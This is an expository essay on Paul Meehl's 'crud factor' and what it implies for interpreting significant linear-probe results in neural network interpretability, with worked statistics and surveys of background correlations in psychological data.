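# The crud factor in interpretability: what a significant probe result shows about a model

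## Probes and what a significant result says

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of almost any two things researchers measure in people to correlate, at least weakly. These correlations are real, so collecting more data does not make them go away. Meehl concluded that finding a nonzero correlation barely tests the theory that predicted it.

The same worry applies to probes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A *probe* is a small supervised model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a network's internal activity. There are probes for parts of speech, sentiment, truthfulness and deception. When a probe beats chance, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on how often probes beat chance on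 properties that nobody had a theory about.

### Representations and concepts

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list using the lists around it. The list at a given layer and position is a *representation*, and the numbers in it are activations. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model examined in much of the early probing work, each representation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A direction in that space can be described by a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the input's score along that direction.

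A *concept* here is the labelled property that a probe learns to predict. The labels come from human annotators or from how someone built the dataset, not from the network, and this limits the method. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for, usually one that already seems relevant to the network's task.

### How researchers train and score a probe

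Suppose the concept is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects true and false statements, runs each through the network, and saves the representation at one layer, often at the last token. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher uses part of the collection as training data and holds out the rest as a test set.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts the raw output into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single row of weights, or a direction, and the prediction is a probability. Training adjusts W and b to bring the predictions on the training examples as close as possible to the labels. Researchers commonly train a probe at every layer to see where the concept is easiest to read.

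Researchers score the probe on the test set, which they did not use to train it. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off between yes and no. For quantities such as sentence length, the usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for. Guessing the average every time gives an R-squared of about zero.

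A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 would be high or low. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report that a probe for named entities (people, places, organisations) in BERT was right 93.5% of the time, and a probe for the beginnings of phrases 85.1%. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1% on named entities, because most words are not part of a name, but only 59.3% on phrase beginnings. The named-entity probe therefore beat guessing by 7.4 percentage points, and the phrase probe by 25.8.

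### The zero null, p-values and effect sizes

A probe can beat chance on a test set by luck, so researchers use significance tests to account for this possibility. They usually test the *zero null*, the hypothesis that the true correlation is exactly zero or that the probe's true accuracy is exactly chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tested hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

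*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a small p-value does not show whether the null hypothesis or one of the test's other assumptions is wrong. The p-value may be small because someone ran many analyses and presented the one that came out small. It also isn't the probability that the null is true, since the calculation assumes that the null is true.

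The mathematics doesn't require the null to be zero. Researchers use zero out of habit, and that habit causes most of the trouble. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026), a history of the practice, mentions drug trials, where researchers may care more about whether side effects stay below a tolerable level than whether there are any. Similarly, a probing study could test whether accuracy exceeds 60%.

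*Effect size* is how strong an association is, as opposed to how sure we are that it is not zero. A p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the number of examples, so even a weak association can have a small p-value if there are enough examples.

Take 10,000 statements, half of them with the concept and half without. Pick one direction in the network's activation space, fixed in advance, and compute each statement's score along it. Suppose the correlation between score and label is r = 0.05. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) The test statistic is

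t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.05 × 99.99 / 0.9987 ≈ 5.0

and the corresponding p-value is about 0.0000006, below one in a million. In most sciences that would pass as overwhelming evidence.

A correlation of 0.05 makes the direction a weak classifier. If the two groups are the same size, their average scores differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores in each group also follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off is midway between the averages, and a classifier using it is right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC is about 0.53, and the R-squared is 0.0025, which means the groups account for 0.25% of the variation in scores.

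Changing only the number of examples shows where the tiny p-value came from:

| Examples | t | p-value | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 15.8 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 52% |

The association is the same in every row. Datasets of these sizes are typical in the field. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. At the upper end, a correlation much weaker than 0.05 would still be significant.

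### Decodable, computed, used

Researchers use probe results to support three different claims. The first is that the concept is *decodable*, meaning that someone can predict the label from the representation. The second is that the network *computed* the concept, meaning that its layers transformed the input in a way that made the concept more explicit. The third is that the network *uses* the concept, meaning that changing the part of the representation that encodes it would change the output.

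A good score on held-out data directly supports only the claim that the concept can be decoded from the model's representations. Even then, the probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also raise the possibility that the probe has "just learned the task" from its training labels. Their selectivity measure compares the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones.

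A result from information theory challenges the claim that the network computed the concept. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that BERT's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. The representations are a fixed function of the sentence, so they cannot add information. They also lose none if different sentences always produce different representations, which is all but certain. Whatever a probe decodes was therefore already in the text. The network can still change the form of that information, for instance by making a property readable with a simple weighted sum when it previously depended on grammar and context.

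How much of this work the network has done has to be measured, and the amount may be small. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a control that had access to each word's identity but not to its neighbours. For part of speech, their estimate of information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Most words have one usual part of speech, which a lookup table can supply, though context matters for some ("blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love"). For the grammatical relations between words, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

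Comparing overall probe results for a representation and a baseline can hide what the network contributed, because the representation may hold less than the baseline in one respect and more in another. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore measured only what a layer offers beyond the word embeddings, the context-free vectors that a network starts from. Measured this way, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. This measure is better evidence of computation than raw accuracy because it excludes what the word embeddings already provide.

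It is harder still to show that the model uses the information a probe finds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the general problem to the fact that probing relies on information, meaning activity that correlates with the world, and leaves open what role that activity plays later in the network. A representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and it can encode properties that did not help in training. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

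To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, researchers have to change the representation and see how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it found, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do much better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered representations. Removing fine-grained part of speech cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. Removing information about where phrases begin, which the probe had decoded with 85.1% accuracy, left word-prediction accuracy about the same (94.0% before, 94.2% after).

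In those runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered word-prediction accuracy by about 0.8 points, so "barely used at this stage" is fairer than "unused". Elazar and colleagues also report that, across their six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). Six data points cannot show that a correlation is absent, so the individual cases are more convincing than the statistic.

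Newer models show similar gaps. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B gave a false answer instead of the true one. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy, but removing the probe's direction did not restore the true answer in any of 25 cases. Removing a direction tied to the false word restored it in 11.

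A probe's direction can mix parts that drive the model's output with parts that mostly do not, and the probe's accuracy gives no way to tell them apart. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into features, which are recurring patterns of activation extracted by a second trained network (a sparse autoencoder). Of the 100 features that lined up best with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, where chance would have produced fewer than one. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

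Even a large effect size does not show that a model uses the information a probe finds. The phrase-boundary probe beat its baseline by 26 points, a much larger effect than r = 0.05, but BERT still predicted words about as well without the phrase-boundary information.

### When nearly every concept passes

The crud problem is that a significant probe result is weak evidence for a hypothesis when nearly everything in a network correlates with nearly everything else. Suppose a researcher believes that a network represents deception and finds a direction that correlates with deceptive statements at p below one in a million. If sentence length, mentions of food and the share of words with Latin roots would all have passed the same test on the same network, a significant result was to be expected whether or not the hypothesis was true. To use invented numbers, say the researcher starts out 20%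 confident and a true hypothesis passes the test 99% of the time. If false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, as a 0.05 significance threshold seems to imply, a pass should raise that confidence to 83%. If false hypotheses pass 95% of the time, the confidence should rise only to 21%.

The crud factor is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a probe fits accidents of its training examples. A linear probe on BERT has 768 weights, and given a few hundred examples it can usually fit random labels perfectly. Overfitting shows up on held-out data because those accidents do not carry over to new examples, and more training data shrinks the gap between training and test scores. A real background correlation is, on average, as strong in the test set as in the training set, and more data only makes its p-value smaller.

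The crud factor is also different from the problem of multiple comparisons. Someone who tests 1,000 concepts that have no relation to a direction will find about 50 of them significant at the 0.05 level by luck. The standard remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a researcher who tests 10,000 concepts would require a p-value below 0.000005. The correlation of 0.05 in the worked example has a p-value well below that. Replication eliminates most lucky findings, but it doesn't eliminate this correlation either, because if the true correlation is 0.05, it will be significant at the 0.05 level in more than 99% of fresh samples of 10,000 statements.

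## Meehl's argument that a nonzero correlation barely tests a theory

Meehl objected to how psychologists interpreted significance tests, not to the arithmetic. They counted a nonzero correlation as support for the theory that had led them to look for it, even though a large enough study would have found one anyway. Meehl made this argument to philosophers of science in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) and to psychologists in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), then filled in the details in a long 1990 paper. He was criticizing the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, personality and social psychology, where researchers rarely refuted or established a theory and instead got bored with it and moved on.

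### What a prediction rests on

A theory needs help to predict anything. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote out the derivation of a prediction like this:

T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

T is the theory, and the dots mean "and". A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories, for instance about what a questionnaire measures. Cp is the ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause, which rules out other systematic influences working against the predicted one. Cn is the assumption that the researcher carried out the study as described. If all of these hold, whenever O₁ happens, O₂ happens too.

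Meehl's example is a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells students that they have failed an exam, then has them make up stories in a personality test and scores the stories for signs that they want company. The prediction depends on the news making students anxious and on the stories revealing what they want. It also depends on other things being equal, which they may not be. For example, a top student may not believe the grade, or may get angry with whoever marked the exam. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false.

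A successful prediction supports the theory only if O₂ was unlikely without it. In 1978 Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary theory of the weather. Correctly predicting some rain in April, or more rain in April than in May, would impress nobody, even with a tiny p-value. Predicting the correct number of rainy days, say seven, would look like luck. Predicting which seven days would be hard to ignore, since there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. Meehl pointed out that two rival schools agree on this requirement. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper want scientists to expose their theories to refutation, while Bayesians treat evidence as raising or lowering a theory's probability.

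### Real correlations that support no theory in particular

Most of the studies Meehl had in mind predicted only that two variables are related, or that one group scores higher than another. He argued that some relation nearly always exists. In a 1967 example, he took two variables that seem unrelated, schoolchildren's speed at naming colours and their fathers' religion. Religion is related to social class, which is related to how keen children are to do well at school tasks. Intelligence is related to both the father's occupation and the child's colour vocabulary. Children from churches with colourful ceremonies may also pay more attention to colour. Children of two denominations would have exactly the same average speed only if all these influences were equal or cancelled out precisely. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken also had survey data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors, in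 which most pairs of variables were significantly related.

The statistician Joseph Berkson had already made the statistical half of this argument in 1938, in a passage collected in the anthology *Everything Is Correlated*. He argued that a test of whether data follow a normal curve will always reject the curve when given something like 200,000 real observations, and that a procedure doesn't test anything if everyone knows its result beforehand.

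Correlations due to crud are not statistical errors. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. When crud makes a result significant, the null is false, so the researcher is right to reject it. Meehl stressed that such correlations are facts about the world, with causes that someone who knew enough could explain. Chance alone doesn't produce many of them. A simulation in *Everything Is Correlated* used 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each, and only 0.2% of the correlations were stronger than 0.1.

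Researchers go wrong when they move from the statistical hypothesis to the theory. Meehl compared psychology with farming research, where significance tests had a good reputation. If plots with potash yield more corn than plots without it, the only sensible explanation is that potash helps corn grow. The statistical hypothesis and the theory are practically the same, so rejecting the null settles the question. But he thought that when a result fits a theory of personality, a group of graduate students could come up with a dozen rival explanations for it over a morning's coffee, so rejecting the null does little to support the theory.

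The claim that a probe can decode a property from a model is like Meehl's potash example, because it is practically the same as the statistical hypothesis. Claims that the model computes or uses the property are more like his example of a theory of personality, and a background correlation is one of the rival explanations for the probe's result.

### Better data can make the test easier

In physics, a theory usually predicts a number or the shape of a curve. Better instruments and more measurements narrow the range of results that agree with it, so a false theory becomes harder to defend. But Meehl noticed that in psychology, a theory that predicts only the direction of a difference faces an easier test as the data improve, because a more sensitive study can detect whatever small difference is there.

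To estimate how often a theory would pass such a test by chance, Meehl imagined two urns, one of theories and one of experiments. A researcher draws one from each and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group. Since the null hypothesis is always false, one group does score higher, and half the time it is the experimental group. With enough power (the probability that a study detects a difference that exists), about half of these predictions succeed, even though the theories are unrelated to the experiments. Meehl compared this to a meteorologist who correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

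Meehl's contrast with physics is easy to miss, even though it is in italics in the first paragraph of his 1967 paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a critic of significance testing, admitted in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the paper many times without noticing it.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a success is worth. It is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds. A true theory can pass at most 100% of the time, so if crud lets false theories pass half the time, a success can at most double the odds. In 1990 Meehl applied a ratio of 2 to a theory with a one-in-ten chance of being right, which he considered generous for soft psychology. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, and the theory still has only an 18% chance.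 (He rounded this to 20%.)

An invented example shows how the ratio changes with the amount of data. Suppose the background correlations in a field follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a false theory is tested on one of them drawn at random. One kind of theory predicts only that the correlation is positive, and passes if the result is significant at the 0.05 level in that direction. The other kind predicts a correlation of 0.10, and passes if the observed value is within 1.96 standard errors of 0.10. If a theory of either kind is true, the actual correlation is 0.10.

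| Examples | False theory passes, predicting "positive" | Likelihood ratio | False theory passes, predicting 0.10 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 2.1 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 3.0 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 2.3 | 9% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 48% | 2.1 | 3% | 32 |

With 100 examples, even a true theory passes the "positive" test only 26% of the time, so increasing to 1,000 helps. After that, more data makes a pass weaker evidence for the theory, and the ratio settles at 2, a limit that doesn't apply to the numerical prediction. Meehl's paradox therefore applies to studies that already have reasonable power.

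The psychology studies of Meehl's day were far smaller than this. Meehl looked through some journals and found a typical size of about 37 people per group. He calculated that if the average background correlation were 0.30, a theory paired at random with two variables would succeed about one time in three. At 0.40, it would succeed 43% of the time. Researchers who trust the 0.05 threshold assume it would succeed one time in twenty. He thought his own figures were too low, because psychologists don't guess directions at random. Good traits tend to go together, so psychologists can use common sense to guess the sign correctly more often than not, whatever the theory.

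Successful predictions can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but they seldom are. Ten independent successes that each doubled the odds of the theory would multiply those odds by about 1,000. If one background influence such as social class produces all ten correlations, and anyone could predict all ten signs from common sense, the ten successes together support the theory little more than one would.

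### A probe does not risk even the sign

A psychologist who predicts a positive correlation can at least be wrong about the direction. In ordinary probing, nobody predicts the direction, and training gives each of the probe's weights whichever sign fits the labels. An activation that happens to be higher for false statements gets a negative weight and helps the probe just as much as one that is higher for true statements. Background correlations carry over to the test set, so the probe beats chance there too.

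This removes the 50% risk. As the amount of data grows, the probability that a false hypothesis passes approaches 1 instead of one half. The likelihood ratio also approaches 1, at which point passing the test doesn't change the odds. In the earlier example of a researcher who starts out 20% confident, the ratio was 1.04, already close to this limit.

Training a probe also combines many weak correlations, and a researcher who tries every layer can report the one where the probe scores best. So a probe can score well above chance on a concept even if no single activation correlates strongly with it.

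A researcher could make the prediction riskier by fixing the direction on one dataset and predicting its sign on another. This works only if the two datasets have unrelated background correlations. If true statements are shorter than false ones in both datasets, for example, the sign will carry over for that reason alone. Even when the background correlations are unrelated, the test only brings the ratio back to about 2.

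### The other obfuscating factors

In 1990, Meehl listed crud as the sixth of ten "obfuscating factors". It is one of four that make bad theories look good. The other three are pilot studies that researchers use to pick promising effects, researchers' reluctance to submit null results, and editors' reluctance to publish them. Loose derivations, doubtful auxiliary theories, a doubtful ceteris paribus clause, experimenter error and low power make good theories look bad. The tenth factor, which can work either way, is the habit of calling a test "valid" because earlier studies found a modest correlation with what it should measure, and then forgetting how modest the correlation was.

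Loose derivation is common in probing. Suppose a researcher reasons that a model represents truth, so a linear probe on the last token at a middle layer should separate true statements from false ones. This prediction relies on the unstated premises that the model stores truth along a direction, at that layer and by that token, and in the same way for arithmetic as for geography. If the probe fails, any of these premises could be false, and the researcher can keep the hypothesis by trying another layer or a nonlinear probe. According to the summary of his view in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), Meehl thought a theory deserves such rescues if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. A series of above-chance probe scores would not meet that condition.

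The auxiliary assumptions in probing are mostly about the dataset. The labels must be right, and the two groups of examples must differ in nothing a probe could detect except the concept. A false auxiliary can count against a true hypothesis, as Meehl stressed, but in probing it can just as easily support a false one. For example, if the false statements in a dataset contain more negations than the true ones, a probe can score well on "truth" by detecting negation.

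Meehl worked through an example of how doubtful auxiliaries lower a true theory's chance of passing a test. He gave two auxiliaries a probability of 0.85 each, the ceteris paribus clause 0.80, the experimental conditions 0.90, and the study a power of 0.96. The product is 0.50. He printed 0.59, which leaves out one of the auxiliaries. A wholly false theory in a field with an effective crud factor of 0.40 succeeds 43% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. This ratio is slightly too low because it counts every study with a false assumption as a failure, when crud would make some of them succeed. If 43% of those succeed as well, the true theory passes 71% of the time and the ratio is 1.6.

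Psychologists told Meehl that nobody relies on one study and that they look at the whole literature. In 1978 he wrote that a reviewer usually makes a table with asterisks for significant results, counts seven for the theory and three against, and concludes that the theory is doing well. He found this preposterous, since a failed prediction should count for more than a successful one. Selective publication makes the count even less informative. In his 1990 example, every positive result is published but only about a quarter of the negative ones are. With the missing auxiliary put back, 79% of the published studies of the true theory are successes, compared with 74% for the false one.

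### What Meehl exempted

Meehl limited his 1990 critique to studies that test an explanatory theory, use correlational data, and predict no more than a difference or a nonzero correlation. He wrote that most of the critique does not apply to "purely technological generalizations". If a sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide risk, a clinician can use it without knowing why it works. The same is true of a probe used only as a detector, for example to flag deceptive answers, although its users still need to know how often it is wrong and whether it will work on new inputs.

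By "correlational" Meehl meant data on people who were not randomly assigned to treatments. He also included experiments whose interpretation depends on a trait the participants already have, like introversion in the false-grade study. Lykken and several graduate students thought he should have included all experiments. Meehl had leaned toward that view in 1967, when he argued that almost anything an experimenter does to people will affect their attention or arousal a little. He expected that a large enough study would find a difference between hungry and well-fed people in naming colours.

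Ordinary probing is correlational because the researcher records activations without intervening on them and correlates them with labels. Using pairs of sentences that differ in one word makes probing more like an experiment on the input. Meehl's 1967 argument still applies, because changing a word usually changes many activations for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Replies from defenders

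A directional prediction does test a theory. A reader commenting on Gelman's post pointed out that psychologists often treat zero as a boundary. They predict a positive correlation, and if it is really negative, more data will show that. Meehl's factor of 2 comes from this kind of test. But as the reader added, the test is strong only when the outcome it excludes was a serious possibility. A trained probe with plenty of data is very unlikely to score reliably below chance on held-out examples of the same kind.

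Other psychologists granted that tiny correlations become significant in huge samples but thought nobody would be misled by them. Meehl answered that whether people are misled depends on how large the background correlations are. He did not believe they were negligible, but he admitted neither he nor anyone else had accurate figures for their size. His students and colleagues saw this as the weakest part of his argument.

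A further objection to the urns, a technical one, was that no statistician could define the population of all theories and all experiments. Meehl agreed, but replied that the 0.05 level refers to an equally vague population, all the studies anyone might run, so a psychologist who rejects the urns on this ground should give up significance tests as well.

What to do instead is less clear. Meehl wanted theories to make riskier predictions. A handout by Meehl (2003) contrasts the weak use of a significance test, which is to reject a null of zero, with the strong use, which is to try to reject a number that the theory predicts. In a 1997 chapter he had proposed an index of corroboration, which Hogarty, in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, describes as the precision of the prediction multiplied by how close the data come to it. Meehl suggested that a theory that cannot predict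 a number might still predict a range, a rank order or the shape of a curve. Gelman accepts Meehl's criticism but doubts that psychologists should imitate physics, because any exact model of human behaviour will be a gross oversimplification. He recommends that they build the best model they can, expect it to fail, and improve it when it does. Both approaches require a hypothesis to predict more than that some probe will beat chance.

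### "Crud" as a way to dismiss results

The argument can also be misused. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) argues that psychologists bring up the crud factor mainly to dismiss small significant effects, which makes it "a convenient tool" for getting rid of unwanted results. Taken seriously, the crud factor should greatly inconvenience everyone in the field, including the people who invoke it. In *Travel Grant Report*, Orben says she went through about 200 works on the subject and found the term used with many different definitions.

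*Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* is a recent example of the drift. It cites Meehl to explain why some psychometricians regard correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 as inconsequential. Meehl's argument weakens the inference from a correlation to a theory, but it doesn't show that the correlation is inconsequential. A correlation of 0.10 may matter a great deal in practice, and one of 0.40 may support no theory if unrelated variables in the same field also correlate at 0.40.

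Someone who dismisses a probe result as crud is claiming that probes do about as well on other concepts in the same network, and that claim needs evidence too. Meehl wrote that the proper baseline for a theory is the crud factor in its field rather than zero. He wasn't sure the large studies needed to estimate it would be worth the trouble, but he leaned slightly towards yes.

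## How large background correlations are in human data

Meehl and Lykken measured how common background correlations are, but not how strong they are. In 1966 the University of Minnesota surveyed 57,000 high-school seniors about their families, hobbies, religion and plans. Meehl and Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables and found that all 105 pairs were significantly related, 101 of them with p-values below one in a million. They never published the analysis, but Meehl summarised it in 1990, and *Everything Is Correlated* reprints the passage. When they counted each hobby and school club as a separate yes-or-no variable, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% were significantly related. The median variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44. Most of the exceptions involved a few variables that were unreliable or lumped unlike categories together.

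In a sample this large, a correlation of only 0.008 between two yes-or-no variables is enough for significance at the 0.05 level, and 0.02 is enough at the one-in-a-million level. Some of Meehl's examples were much stronger. 83% of Baptist pupils said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans, which would be a correlation of about 0.17 if the two groups were the same size. In one Lutheran synod, 67% of pupils sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% in another, which would be a correlation of about 0.09 on the same assumption. Meehl picked these examples because they were amusing, so the typical pair was probably weaker.

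### Other large samples

The psychologist David Bakan analyzed tests taken by about 60,000 Americans. He split the results by arbitrary criteria, such as east or west of the Mississippi, and every comparison was statistically significant.

Meehl's other dataset came from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental illness. About 25,000 men and 25,000 women had filled it in at the Mayo Clinic. The sexes differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items, although the test's makers had included fewer than a tenth of the items with masculinity or femininity in mind. The 507 included "I like poetry" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough".

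Waller (2004) ran Meehl's urn thought experiment on answers from 81,485 people to a later version of the questionnaire. A computer picked items at random and tested a randomly chosen prediction about which sex would score higher. Of 511 predictions, 46% succeeded, close to the half that Meehl had expected. Many of the differences were 50 to 100 times their standard errors. In a sample this large, that corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.18 to 0.35 between sex and answer, so the successes were not all due to tiny differences that only a huge sample could detect.

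Those three datasets consist of questionnaires and tests. Smith and colleagues (2007) looked at a wider mix of 96 behavioural, social and physiological characteristics in 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79. If all the characteristics had been independent, about 228 of the 4,560 pairs would have been significant at the 0.05 level, but 2,447 were. At the 0.0001 level, the expected number was less than one, but 1,378 pairs were significant.

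| Data | People | Share of tests significant at 0.05 | Weakest correlation that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota pupils, 45 variables | 57,000 | 92% | 0.008 |
| Mayo Clinic patients, sex and 550 items | about 50,000 | 92% | 0.009 |
| Waller's sample, sex and random items | 81,485 | 46% in a direction chosen at random | 0.007 |
| British women, 96 characteristics | 4,286 | 54% | 0.03 |

The last column is approximate and assumes simple two-way comparisons, but it shows that the British sample, which was much smaller, could not detect the weakest correlations. The 54% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the British women's characteristics were less connected than the Minnesota pupils' answers.

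Smith and colleagues also reported that the median correlation among the significant pairs was 0.08, so roughly a quarter of all pairs were at least that strong. They warned against ignoring correlations of this size, because many can act together. In earlier work they had considered 15 social and behavioural risk factors, each weakly related to both vitamin C levels and heart disease. Together, these factors could make vitamin C look strongly protective, accounting for 40% lower odds of heart disease in the top quarter of vitamin C levels than in the bottom quarter. Randomised trials of vitamins had mostly not found the benefits that observational studies suggested.

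### Strength depends on how people are measured

Meehl's highest figures come from questionnaire scales, which combine the answers to many items. The clinical scales of the MMPI typically correlated at 0.35 to 0.40 with one another, even though some of them describe nearly opposite conditions. The 20 scales of another personality test, the California Psychological Inventory, had an average correlation of 0.44. Even a set of mental tests that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had made as varied as possible had an average correlation of 0.28.

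Part of this background correlation comes from the method of measurement. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which is enough to make their answers correlate. Mulaik and colleagues (1997) objected that it is unsurprising for the same people's answers to different items to be related. That is a fair warning against treating 0.40 as the background for psychology in general. But the correlations are still real, and a researcher who tests a theory with two scales from one questionnaire has to account for them whatever their source.

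Lykken tried to remove as much overlap as he could. He used a wide mix of traits, hobbies, and political and religious opinions, corrected for respondents' tendency to agree, and extracted factors that were uncorrelated by construction. People's estimated scores on these factors still correlated at 0.12 on average, and a few pairs exceeded 0.30. In 1968 he had guessed that "unrelated" psychological variables would correlate at about 0.20 if researchers could measure them without error. He wanted someone to estimate the figure properly and use it as a Plimsoll mark, the line on a ship's hull that shows how heavily it may be loaded.

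Whether the background correlation is 0.10 or 0.30 matters a lot in small studies and much less in large ones. Meehl's estimate that a randomly paired theory succeeds one time in three assumed a background of 0.30. With a background of 0.10 and the same 37 people per group, it would succeed only about 8% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. With the same 0.10 background and 500 people per group, it would succeed about 40% of the time. Critics who thought background correlations were too small to matter therefore had a reasonable objection for the typical study of Meehl's day, but it weakens as datasets grow.

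### Chance and random assignment

Sampling error rarely produces correlations above 0.1 in large samples, as the simulation of unrelated variables showed. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, which is 0.032 for the simulation's 1,000 cases and 0.015 for the British women. If the women's characteristics had been independent, practically no pair would have reached a correlation of 0.08, but about a quarter did.

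In a sample of 100 cases, about a third of independent pairs would show correlations above 0.1 in absolute value by chance, so a table of correlations from a small study mixes crud with sampling error. To measure crud, researchers need either a large sample or a way to subtract the sampling error.

Random assignment gives a more direct check, because a coin flip shares no causes with anything about the person. Daniël Lakens (2014) analysed ten measures from Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with 6,344 participants. Men and women differed significantly on seven of the ten, though the differences were small, around 0.09 standard deviations, which is a correlation of about 0.045. Lakens then compared the same measures between people who had been randomly given a high or a low number before estimating an unrelated quantity, and none differed significantly. This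 shows that the background correlations largely disappear when groups are assigned by chance, but it doesn't rule out very small effects of the assignment, because a sample of this size would usually miss anything much below 0.05 standard deviations.

Oakes (1975) had made a similar argument against Meehl with a much bigger experiment. About 13,000 American pupils received two hours a day of special instruction in reading and mathematics, and their progress did not differ significantly from that of 10,000 others. If everything an experimenter does has some detectable effect, as Meehl suggested in 1967, the effect should have been easy to find in a sample this large. These results support Meehl's narrower position from 1990, which confined the crud factor to correlational research.

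### A cut-off at 0.10

Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'*, measured background correlations with aggression in two large surveys that other researchers also search for findings. They chose 15 variables with little theoretical relevance to aggression from the US National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health and correlated each one with participants' self-reported delinquency. They also chose 14 nonsensical variables from the British survey Understanding Society and correlated them with conduct problems.

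Many of the 29 correlations were significant, and some approached or exceeded 0.10. Ferguson and Heene concluded that researchers should not interpret a correlation below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis. Unlike a significance threshold, this cutoff does not get easier to pass as the sample grows. But some of the irrelevant variables passed it, so a correlation of 0.11 may not support a hypothesis either. The cutoff also comes from two surveys and two closely related outcomes, so there is no particular reason to expect it to apply to other outcomes, such as memory or income.

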